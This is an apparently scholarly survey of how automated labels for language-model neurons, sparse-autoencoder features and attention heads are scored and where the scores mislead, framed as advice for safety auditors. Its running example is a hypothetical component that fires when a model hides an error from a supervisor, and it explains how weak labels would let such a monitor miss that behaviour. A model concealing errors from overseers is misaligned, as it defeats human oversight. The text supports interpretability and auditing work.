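Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe a stricter score in *Automated Interpretability*. It replaces GPT-2's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes. This takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

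According to OpenAI's summary of the work, published under the same title, over 1,000 neurons received a label that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of all the neurons. The vast majority of labels scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Lee and colleagues rescored a random sample from all layers and got an average of 0.12, though they had to use GPT-3.5 for the simulation. Labels for neurons in larger models scored even worse.

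The format of the examples does not seem to be the obstacle. Lee and colleagues tried showing the plain text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens. That raised the average score of GPT-3.5's labels from 0.096 to 0.125 but made no difference to GPT-4's. They also rescored neurons whose published scores were above 0.35, which averaged only 0.23 the second time. The weaker simulator accounts for part of the drop. Selection probably accounts for some of the rest, since a neuron picked for its high score on a few excerpts will usually score lower on others.

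### Scores on random text and on chosen text

Bills and colleagues scored labels on random excerpts alone and on a "top-and-random" mixture of five excerpts with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Scores were quite low on the random excerpts, but Atkinson and Feucht call those on the mixture "more encouraging". The 0.8 threshold refers to scores on the mixture.

The mixture helps when a component rarely fires. The component in the opening example fires on 1% of passages, so about 90% of samples of ten random passages contain no firing for a prediction to correlate with. But the mixture also changes what the score measures. The table gives the correlation between label and firing for the three labels from that example, first on the whole collection and then on a sample made up half of firing passages and half of random ones. The label in the third row extends "medical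 text" to cover another 5,000 passages picked at random.

| Label | All 100,000 passages | Half firing, half random |
|---|---|---|
| A: "everyday prose" | 0 | 0 |
| B: "medical text" | .25 | .59 |
| B, stretched to twice its size | .17 | .55 |
| C: "hiding an error from a supervisor" | .07 | .07 |

The score of "medical text" more than doubles, although neither the label nor the component has changed. Broadening the label lowers its score by almost a third on the whole collection but by only about 8% on the mixture, a drop too small for a test with ten excerpts to detect. The concealment label's score does not rise on the mixture, so it falls even further behind.

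Huang and colleagues tested the labels of 300 neurons that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each into a sentence, and they searched a large corpus for other text on which the neuron fires. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not in one about Thursday. Among these 300 neurons, the original score did not predict which labels were better. Its correlation with the F1 score was −0.1, although the original scores all lay in a narrow range between 0.8 and 1.

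The method leans towards recall, but its recall was only 0.50 because it favours labels that cover the strongest activations, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every activation above zero. OpenAI makes an important qualification when it interprets a score of 0.8, saying that the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". An auditor who trusted one of these labels would find, on average, that the neuron doesn't activate on a third of the text that matches the label, and that half of its activations are on other text.

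Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 uses the neurons as their labels suggest. For a neuron labelled with years, they could give the model the phrase "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its value for another year, and see whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that GPT-2 uses the neurons this way. OpenAI had warned that its labels describe only the text that makes a neuron fire. A neuron that fires on full stops would get the same label whether it helped the model predict a capital letter or count sentences.

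### Why the strongest examples mislead

If a neuron fires on 1% of excerpts, it fires on 600 of the 60,000, and GPT-4 reads the five strongest. These come from one extreme of the activation range and may not resemble the rest. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found several roles in image-model neurons that the highest activations alone would have hidden. A random sample of firing excerpts would show the component's most common subjects in roughly the right proportions, but it would not help much with rare behaviour. In the opening example, 15 random firing passages have about a 14% chance (1 − 0.99^15) of including a concealment passage, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 passages.

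A neuron's strongest examples can fail to reveal even what is distinctive about it. The best evidence comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took neurons from its final layer and read the ten sentences that activated each one most in each of four collections of text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences gave a date and then a historical event. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each of these three collections suggests a clear label that the top sentences from the other two contradict.

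The researchers then had two annotators look for patterns in such sets of ten sentences. Some sets were for 25 neurons, some were for 33 random directions (randomly weighted sums of all the neurons in the layer), and 29 were sets of randomly picked sentences. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

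The result for random directions is the most damaging because arbitrary mixtures of neurons produce coherent sets of top examples just as often as single neurons do. Coherence alone therefore doesn't show that a neuron has a distinct function. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this result mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, so the sentences furthest in any direction tend to be close together and resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences differ from one collection to the next.

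Many neurons share the same top examples. Among the Quora questions, the most unusual 1% took up 48% of all the top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the layer's 768 neurons, so it does little to distinguish any of them. But removing the unusual sentences did not make the illusion go away.

The study covers few neurons, and BERT's neurons, unlike sparse-autoencoder features, respond to almost everything to some degree. It also found some directions with a stable meaning, along which the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily in all four collections. But sparse autoencoders do not remove the underlying problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained dictionaries with baselines that use random values for part of what is normally learned. The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, and the trained dictionaries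 scored 0.90. A high score for the labels is therefore weak evidence that the features correspond to anything the model uses.

Given the BERT result, auditors who label a component from web text need to recheck the label on the kind of text where the dangerous behaviour would appear, because the component's strongest examples there may look entirely different.

### Detection scoring and near misses

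Predicting an activation for every token is too expensive for modern dictionaries. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the public dictionaries for two small Gemma 2 models would require tens of millions of labels. EleutherAI, a research group, estimates that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own software and an open model.

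The cheaper software uses detection scoring, a yes-or-no version of simulation. A language model reads the label and a batch of texts, then judges whether each text made the feature fire. In a variant called fuzzing, the model judges individual tokens instead of whole texts.

Detection scoring favours broad labels. Suppose that a feature fires on 1,000 of 100,000 passages and that a label fits 10,000 passages, including all of the 1,000. The label has 100% recall but only 10% precision. A judge then applies it correctly to a batch made half of firing passages and half of random silent ones. The judge gets every firing passage right and errs only on the silent passages that the label fits, which are 9,000 out of 99,000, or 9%. The label therefore scores about 95% despite its low precision. Bills and colleagues knew that their labels were too broad, and their paper credits Leo Gao, who discovered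 the neuron for "don't stop", with noticing this first.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) propose harder tests that replace the random silent texts with close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the firing ones but leave the feature silent. If all the silent passages in the example came from the 9,000 that the label fits, the label's score would drop from 95% to 50%, no better than guessing. Ma and colleagues report that close negatives refute wrong labels more effectively and expose biases in existing labelling methods. They also improved the labels in two ways. They wrote each one as a structured list of components, so that it can cover more than one subject, and refined it over several rounds by exploring a tree of possible revisions.

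Close negatives also have a drawback, because they test a label against similar text instead of text in general. "Medical text" covers 60% of the opening component's firings, and it would score 78% in a detection test with random silent passages. If the silent passages were all medical, it would score 30%, which is worse than guessing, yet it would still be the best short description of what the component usually does. A low score against close negatives shows that a label fails to distinguish firing passages from similar silent ones, and an auditor should not conclude that the label is false.

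### Eighteen measures and two sanity checks

So many scoring methods are in use that it is hard to know which to trust. Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 measures through the two tests described earlier, of which recall and precision each failed one. One test halves the set of inputs that a correct label fits, and the other doubles it. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of components in both tests. This must hold for real components in vision and language models and for idealised ones whose activations match a concept exactly.

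The table shows some of the results for real components. The last column comes from a separate test on components whose correct label is known. A measure gets 1 in that column if it scores every correct pairing of component and label above every incorrect one.

| Measure | Score falls when label is too narrow | Score falls when label is too broad | Result | Telling correct labels from incorrect |
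|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fails | .67 |
| Correlation on top-and-random text | 88% | 60% | Fails | .66 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fails | .80 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fails | .80 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 53% | 100% | Fails | .76 |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | Fails | .70 |
| Weighted PMI | 96% | 59% | Depends on settings | .80 |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% | Passes | .81 |
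| Area under precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | Passes | .84 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Passes | .87 |
| Correlation on all text | 99% | 100% | Passes | .88 |

Intersection over union, the overlap measure that Network Dissection uses, also passes, and it always ranks labels in the same order as the F1 score.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a label's success rates on firing and silent inputs. Detection scoring with equal numbers of each measures the same thing, so both have the same weakness with broad labels. Correlation appears near the top of the table and again at the bottom, and the two entries differ only in the text used. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that choosing so many of the strongest activations makes correlation behave more like recall, and they think this is why Huang and colleagues found that labels with such high scores were mediocre.

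Most of the failures occur because components fire rarely. Among idealised components that fire on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall detects a label that is too broad. As firing becomes rarer, silent inputs outnumber the others so heavily that doubling a label's size barely changes the share of silent inputs it classifies correctly. Sparse-autoencoder features are designed to fire rarely, so these measures do worst on them.

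Real labels go wrong by naming "animals" instead of "dogs", not by picking up random inputs, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the broad test with real parent categories. The results were essentially the same. They present the checks only as a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity, for example, passes but is very sensitive to a component's average activation.

An auditor can miss what they are looking for even with a measure that passes. Correlation on all text, like the F1 score, rates "medical text" far higher than the concealment label, so the rare dangerous use would need its own label.

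### Features that miss what they appear to detect

The label "harmful requests" may fit all of a feature's top examples even if the feature does not activate on most other harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activate it: the ten with the strongest activations and five sampled from the rest, favouring high activations. They then asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

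In the terms used so far, this is a form of precision that needs no label, so the researchers can tell a bad feature from a bad description of a good one. When they tried adding automatic labels to the instructions, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

They applied the test to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether the new texts were simply poor examples, human judges compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples. The judges rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the feature.

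About 6% of the features that looked clear were unreliable detectors. This figure probably understates the problem for a safety audit, because the test excluded features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples from 2 million tokens and features that stopped firing when the researchers shortened the text. Together these exclusions removed 79% of the features sampled, and a feature for a rare dangerous behaviour could easily be among them.

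Larger dictionaries also had lower average sensitivity. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on inputs where a more specific feature fires. A feature for mathematics may not fire on algebra because the dictionary has a separate feature for algebra. An auditor who used the general feature to detect mathematics would miss those cases, and could not tell this from the label or the top examples.

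### Agents that test their own labels

Labelling software still makes many of these mistakes. The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes a manual check of the labels that EleutherAI's software gave to the first 50 features in a Gemma 2 dictionary. Of these labels, 38% failed because they were too broad, too narrow, false or unreadable, or because they described the input when the feature was about predicting the output.

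One possible response is to label features without using examples. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add a feature's pattern to a language model's internal activations and train the model to describe it. On a strictly filtered sample of features not seen in training, their largest model agreed with Neuronpedia's label 56% of the time. The labels used for training and testing came from top examples, so the result doesn't show that the method avoids the biases of those examples.

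Another response is to look for evidence against a label. Bills and colleagues had found that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, apply similar tests to "reasoning" features, which researchers had selected because they separate reasoning from other text. A feature selected this way may be distinctive but have a misleading label, because it may respond only to words that usually accompany reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues insert individual tokens into other text to see whether these are enough to make the feature fire, and use a language model to search for counterexamples.

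*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds a labelling method on such tests, with GPT-5 in every role. The system reads the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes four candidate labels. For each candidate, it writes a new text that should activate the feature, runs it through the model being studied and checks the activation. It then accepts the candidate, rejects it, refines it or tries another text. Finally, it combines the accepted candidates, so a feature that responds to two subjects can have a two-part label.

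In one example, Neuronpedia had labelled a feature as English negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't" and found that the feature responds to neither, though it does respond to "can't". Another feature had a label about locks that coordinate parallel computer programs. SAGE confirmed this label in three programming languages and found that the feature does not fire on sentences about door locks. Both new labels state a limit on what the feature responds to, which the strongest examples could not have shown.

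Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-step method, running both with GPT-5, on ten features from each of four layers in three models. Generative accuracy measures whether text written from the label activates the feature, and predictive accuracy measures how well the label predicts activations on held-out text. The figures are averages over the four layers.

| Model | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
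|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | .31 | .64 | .60 | .73 |
| Gemma 2 2B | .42 | .72 | .67 | .74 |
| Qwen3-4b | .17 | .40 | .66 | .68 |

Generative accuracy roughly doubled, but predictive accuracy rose much less, and hardly at all for Qwen3-4b. One would expect this difference from a method that improves precision. SAGE revises its labels until text written from them activates the feature, which is very close to what generative accuracy measures. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that tests based on generated text favour labels that are too narrow, because the generated texts are only some of the texts a label fits. The gain in predictive accuracy is therefore the safer estimate of how much the labels improved overall.

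The gain in precision helps an auditor, because a label with a tested boundary makes a better alarm. But SAGE draws all four of its candidate explanations from the ten texts that activate the component most strongly. If passages about concealment activate the component in the opening example only moderately, "hiding an error from a supervisor" is unlikely to be among the candidates, and SAGE would use its tests to determine exactly which kinds of medical text activate the component.

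## One hundred and one features labelled "plural nouns"

A label can describe a feature correctly and still fail to identify it, because the same words may describe many other features. Labelling methods rarely reveal this because they score each feature separately. McCann looked for repeated labels among 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand, and found that 101 of them were labelled "plural nouns". McCann calls this descriptive collision. The reference class here is the other components, so a label is distinctive if few other features have it.

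The labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), in which Marks, Rager and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and traced which features lead it to choose one word over another. They later added a second model, Gemma 2 2B. The labels average about three words.

### How far a label narrows the choice

The 722 features have only 235 different labels. Of these labels, 129 apply to one feature each, and the other 106 are shared by the remaining 593 features, or 82.1% of all features. The table shows some of the most common labels.

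| Label | Features | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| promotes plural verbs | 18 | 6 |
| predicts plural verbs | 14 | 7 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| promotes plural verb forms | 9 | 1 |

A site is one type of component in one layer, such as the attention output of layer 3. McCann's text gives 18 as the number of layers for "plural nouns", but the paper's table counts sites.

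McCann measures the effect in bits. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log 722 = 9.50 bits, or between nine and ten yes-or-no questions. A label unique to one feature supplies all 9.50 bits. The label "plural animate nouns" narrows the choice to 36 features, so it supplies log(722/36) = 4.33 bits and leaves 5.17. This is PMI again, with features in place of inputs, because the label has a probability of 1 for this feature and 36/722 for features in general. Averaged over all the features, a label supplies 6.65 bits, 70% of the total. The missing 2.85 bits equal a choice among about seven equally likely features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2), and the label "plural nouns" alone accounts for a third of those bits.

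McCann also reports a mean of 3.07 features per label (722 features divided by 235 labels). This understates the problem for someone who starts from a feature, because it counts every label equally and more than half of the labels apply to only one feature. If we average over features instead, McCann's counts imply that a typical feature's label covers about 22 features, including that feature. The figure of seven is lower because taking logarithms reduces the influence of the largest groups.

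### Features selected for what they share

These numbers depend heavily on which features the researchers labelled. Marks and colleagues mainly studied subject-verb agreement. They gave the model pairs of sentences such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured how much it preferred "are" to "is". For each feature, they estimated how that preference would change if the feature's activation in one sentence were replaced with its activation in the other. The features with large effects form the circuit. A feature therefore enters an agreement circuit only if its activation differs between a singular and a plural subject, so a label like "plural nouns" largely restates why the feature was selected.

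Thirteen of the 15 most common labels are about grammatical number, and they cover 307 features. Leaving them out gives a rough idea of how much they inflate the result. Of the other 415 features, 69% still share a label, but a label now narrows the choice to about 2.4 features on average instead of seven. So repeated labels are common even outside grammatical number, but most of the lost information comes from labels on that subject. Labels supply 62% of the possible bits for Gemma and 81% for Pythia, and McCann similarly concedes that this gap is largely because the labelled Gemma features are more concentrated on one subject.

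The small sample has the opposite effect. The collection has labels for only 277 of the more than 600,000 features in the Pythia dictionaries. If someone labelled all of them in three words each, every common label would cover far more features than it does now. The 82.1% therefore applies only to this collection and can't be used as an estimate for a whole dictionary.

The feature counts also don't add up. McCann lists 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features and reports removing one duplicate, which should leave 746, not 722. The 24 missing features are too few to change the overall picture.

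The labels were also never meant to identify single features. According to the code repository for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, they are mainly used to plot circuits. The project page describes labelling each feature and then grouping the features by function, and a diagram made this way needs several features to share a label.

The labellers did notice finer differences. Their notes describe various "plural nouns" features as active in algebra, in scientific and coding contexts, or in several languages. Only 70 of the 722 features have a note, but 39 of those notes contain a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". McCann's count uses only the short labels, so it leaves out some of the information in the collection.

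A model may also represent the same concept at several layers as it passes information from one to the next. McCann accepts that such repeats can be harmless but does not separate them from other features that share a label. Repeats across layers can't account for all the shared labels, because the 101 "plural nouns" features are at only 18 sites, an average of more than five per site, and all ten features labelled "she" are at the same site.

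### Why detection scoring misses shared labels

A feature's detection score depends only on its label and its own activations. A hundred other features could have the same label without changing the score. McCann proves a narrow version of this, that two features with the same label must receive the same score if they fire on the same test texts. McCann calls the result trivial in form, and few pairs of features will meet its condition exactly.

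McCann is only partly right that collision is independent of earlier problems, including the bias of detection scoring towards recall. If "plural nouns" had perfect recall and precision for two features, both would fire on exactly the texts that match the label, and no description of those texts could tell the features apart. The label must be wrong about at least one feature if the two fire on different texts. If the 101 features never fired on the same text, the label's precision would average less than 1%, because each matching text could activate at most one of them.

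A good measure of precision would therefore reveal many of the shared labels that matter, without comparing features. Detection scoring misses them because it mostly measures recall. Comparing features does add a useful list of those that an auditor might confuse with the one in question.

### Discrimination scoring, step by step

McCann's main proposal is a score that tests a label against the feature's nearest neighbours:

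1. Run a collection of texts through the model and record which texts each feature fires on.
2. Find the k features most similar to the one under test by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of texts on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does.
3. For each neighbour, draw m pairs of texts. In each pair, the feature fires on one text and the neighbour doesn't, and the reverse holds for the other text.
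4. Give a language model the feature's label and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each text.
5. Count the share of pairs in which the feature's own text gets the higher probability, and average this over the neighbours.

Suppose a feature fires on plural nouns in mathematical writing, and a collection contains 100 short snippets on which it fires. A second feature, for plural nouns in computer code, fires on 80 snippets. Both features fire on 60 of the same snippets, perhaps because these come from manuals for numerical software, so their Jaccard similarity is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.50. A third feature fires on mathematical writing in general. It fires on 200 snippets, including 90 of the first feature's, for a similarity of 90/210 = 0.43. If k is 2, the second and third features are the first feature's neighbours. With four pairs for each, three possible labels for the first feature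 would score roughly as follows.

| Label | Pairs right against the code feature | Pairs right against the mathematics feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | .75 |
| "mathematical writing" | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | .75 |
| "plural nouns in mathematical writing" | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

The label "plural nouns" fits both texts in every pair that compares this feature with the code feature, so the language model can only guess and gets about half right. The label "mathematical writing" also fails to distinguish this feature from the mathematics feature. Only the third label distinguishes it from both neighbours.

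McCann proposed this score but did not run it, so nobody knows how well existing labels would do. One weakness of the definition is that it can miss two features that have the same label but never fire together, even though the label clearly hides a difference between them. Suppose a fourth feature fires on plural nouns in recipes. It may well be labelled "plural nouns" too, but if it shares no snippets with the first feature, their similarity is zero and it is never chosen as a neighbour. Adding every feature with the same label to the set of neighbours would fix this.

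Nested features cause another difficulty. If one feature fires only on texts where a more general feature also fires, it never fires alone, so step 3 cannot produce a pair. Ties are also a problem, because McCann expects a label that fits both features to score about 0.5, but the formula as written counts a tie as a failure. If a language model gave both texts a probability of 0.9, the label would score 0. Counting each tie as half would give the expected result.

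Scoring a label takes considerable work. McCann suggests eight neighbours and four pairs for each, which comes to 32 pairs, or 64 judgements, per feature. Even with 32 pairs, the score is so imprecise that a label no better than guessing will often score anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

Researchers have run other contrastive tests, but not on labels. In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) used GPT-4.1 to write 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories and measured how differently a dictionary's features respond to the two stories in each pair. Their scores rank pairs of dictionaries in the same order as an established benchmark 77% of the time. The method doesn't use labels, and it keeps only the largest difference in the dictionary, so adding a hundred copies of the best feature wouldn't change the score.

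### Dividing by the number of features

McCann also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that have the label, a correction that needs no new judgements. If "plural nouns" has a detection score of 0.95 for some feature, the corrected score is 0.95/101, or about 0.009.

This correction penalises true labels. The false label "Portuguese cookery" would get a detection score of about 0.5 on the same feature, the result of guessing. If no other feature had that label, its corrected score would still be 0.5, more than fifty times the score of the true label. The labeller could also write "plural nouns, number 57" and recover the full 0.95 without adding any information about the feature. A label's corrected score also drops whenever someone gives the same label to another feature, although neither the label nor the first feature has changed.

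The correction is a form of weighted PMI. Dividing by the number of features with a label is the same, up to a constant, as dividing by the label's probability among all features. Taking logarithms turns this division into the penalty for common descriptions at full weight, λ = 1. Even at MILAN's much lower weight of 0.2, the true label, "plural nouns", would score 0.38, still below the false label. It would score higher than the false label only if λ were below about 0.14.

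### Labels written by machines

McCann predicts that labels written by language models repeat at least as often as these human ones, but did not measure it. Counting identical labels might suggest the opposite, because language models vary their wording, so a fair count would have to group labels by meaning. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o-mini labelled a Pythia-70M feature "references to plural forms of nouns" and a GPT-2 Small feature "plural nouns and their variations". McCann's method would count these as two unique labels, although neither label distinguishes the two features. The human collection has the same problem on a smaller scale, since "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three labels.

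The best evidence on the quality of machine labels is a manual check by Meng and colleagues. For 200 random features from one dictionary for Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model, they compared each feature's strongest examples with its Neuronpedia label. The examples had no clear pattern for 155 of the features. Of the other 45 labels, 23 were accurate and 22 were inaccurate, so only 11.5% of the features had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. The check covered only one layer of one model, but it suggests that vague or wrong labels are a bigger problem in such dictionaries than accurate labels that several features share.

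When the examples have nothing in common, a labeller can easily fall back on words that fit almost any text. Meng and colleagues guarded against this when they selected labels for training. Their instructions capped the specificity score of phrases such as "sentence endings" at 2 out of 5, unless the examples shared a more concrete role that the label named. But they filtered each feature separately, so a specific label could pass no matter how many features shared it.

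Their trained model also gives different features nearly the same description. It described one pair of features as "lessons learned" and "lessons", and another pair as "recent events and time" and "recent events". The fixed patterns of the features in each pair point in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.09 and 0.18, where 1 would mean the same direction. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

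The study's main measure, agreement with Neuronpedia's label, could not detect the problem because the language model that judged agreement also accepted descriptions broader or narrower than the reference. For example, it would accept "lessons" for a feature whose reference label is "lessons learned".

### What a shared label does to a search

Suppose an auditor searches a dictionary for features about hiding errors and finds ten with the same label. The search has worked well, because one query returned all ten. But the auditor might then pick one and treat it as the model's only feature for hiding errors. An alarm based on that feature would miss any cases where only the other nine fire. Switching it off might leave the behaviour intact, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the label was false or that the model doesn't rely on such features. McCann makes a similar point about research,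 where a claim that a model uses "the plural nouns feature" really means that it uses one of 101.

Different wording harms a label search more than shared wording does. Three language models labelled one Gemma 2 2B feature on Neuronpedia "elements related to annotations in programming code", "annotation", and "annotation or judicial nominees". An auditor who searched for judges would find the feature only through the third label. A Neuronpedia user labelled a GPT-2 Small neuron "-s and -es endings of plural nouns". GPT-4 Turbo's label for it mentions only groups of letters found in common noun or verb forms, so a search of the machine labels for "plural" would miss it.

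A shared label is harmless when the auditor intends to treat all the features with that label the same way. For example, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender alone. They then inspected each of the 67 features that mattered most to its decisions. They switched off all 55 that they judged irrelevant to profession, many of which detected gendered names or pronouns.

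On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Its answers matched the person's gender in 54.0% of cases, down from 87.4% and close to the 50% expected by chance. It didn't matter whether several of the 55 features shared the label "she", because the researchers only had to decide whether each feature was about gender or about the job.

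## An attention head judged on one task and on ordinary text

Labels for neurons and features mostly describe the inputs that activate them. Researchers more often name an attention head after its effect on the model's output, and that effect can vary greatly with the kind of text. For example, head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019, lowers the score of the right answer on one narrow task but improves the model's predictions on ordinary web text. The two studies that established this are dated, since the model is tiny and software now does much of what the researchers did by hand, but the disagreement between their labels is still instructive.

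### What an attention head does

A language model keeps a list of numbers for every token in a text, and each layer adds to the numbers in these lists. At a given token, an attention head compares that token's list with the lists of the tokens up to that point and turns the comparison into weights that sum to 1. It then collects information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, transforms it and adds the result to the current token's list. Explaining a head therefore means explaining which tokens it attends to and what it adds to the list as a result.

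After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities of being the next token. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, both numbered from zero, so head 10.7 is in the second-to-last layer.

### Indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

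The paper's main measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). "John" is the foil here. The measure ignores every other word in the vocabulary, and it would not detect a head that lowered both names' logits by the same amount.

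To find the heads responsible, the researchers used a form of activation patching, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a sentence from the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats, and save the head's output.
3. Run the original sentence again with the saved output in place of the head's own, and see how much the logit difference changes.

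In their version, path patching, the saved output affects the final logits directly but not through later attention heads.

If a head helps with the task, patching it should reduce the logit difference. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 did reduce it. These heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, and Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. But patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 increased the difference by a large amount. These two heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads. They guessed that the negative heads help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

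The study grouped 26 heads into a circuit, a part of the network that accounts for most of its performance on a task. The full circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the whole model's. A simpler circuit without the negative heads came within 0.1, although it did worse when the researchers removed further heads at random. An auditor who checked only whether a circuit reproduces the model's answers would have had no reason to include head 10.7.

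### Copy suppression on web text

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the same head on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They concluded that its main role is a mechanism with three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they favour "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
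3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" more probable.

The same mechanism produces the head's behaviour on IOI sentences. The name movers predict "Mary", and head 10.7 attends to the earlier "Mary" and lowers its logit. The only difference is that in these sentences the repeated word is the right answer.

The researchers first sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, and 80% of the sample were cases of copy suppression. A sample of the strongest examples can easily mislead, as earlier cases showed, so they also examined the head's weights, which do not depend on any choice of text. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. The exceptions include many function words, such as "of" and "the". For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the model is predicting a token, the head attends more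 to that token than to any other.

### How much of the head the account covers

The main test is an ablation, in which the researchers delete part of a component's output and measure the damage. They kept only the parts needed for copy suppression and replaced everything else with its average value. They kept the head's responses to only 5% of the tokens it can attend to, the ones the model considered most likely to come next. They then kept only the part of each response that lowers that same token's logit.

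They measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart:

share explained = 1 − (KL after the partial ablation / KL after removing the head's whole direct effect)

The result was 76.9%, meaning that the reduced head changed the model's predictions 23.1% as much as removing the head did. Other ways of measuring gave quite different figures.

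| Test | Share explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, all predictions | 76.9% |
| KL divergence, the 1% of predictions the head affects most | 88.1% |
| Net change in loss | 82% |
| Absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from the predicted tokens alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections | 61% |

Loss is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. In the net figure, improved predictions offset worsened ones, and the head worsens almost as many as it improves. The absolute figure counts every change, and by that measure copy suppression explains less than half of what the head does.

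The 76.9% needs a comparison for the same reason that a label's recall does. McDougall and colleagues applied the ablation to other heads in the last three layers and found that it preserved more than 50% of the effect for many of them. Head 10.7 still had the highest score, so the description suits it best. But a head that does something else would probably still get a good part of the 76.9% on this test.

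### What each account gets right

Patching correctly showed that head 10.7 lowers the logit of the right name, which very few heads do strongly. But the label "negative name mover" is wrong, because both "negative" and "name mover" describe the test sentences more than the head.

Suppose earlier layers put "Mary" ahead of "John" by 5, and the head lowers "Mary" by 1.5, leaving a lead of 3.5. The output saved from the sentence with unrelated names lowers those names instead, so patching it in restores the lead to 5 and the head looks harmful. If the earlier layers had wrongly put "John" ahead by 5, the head would have lowered "John" by 1.5 and looked helpful in the same test. GPT-2 Small puts the right name ahead in 99.3% of IOI sentences, so the test almost never includes the second case.

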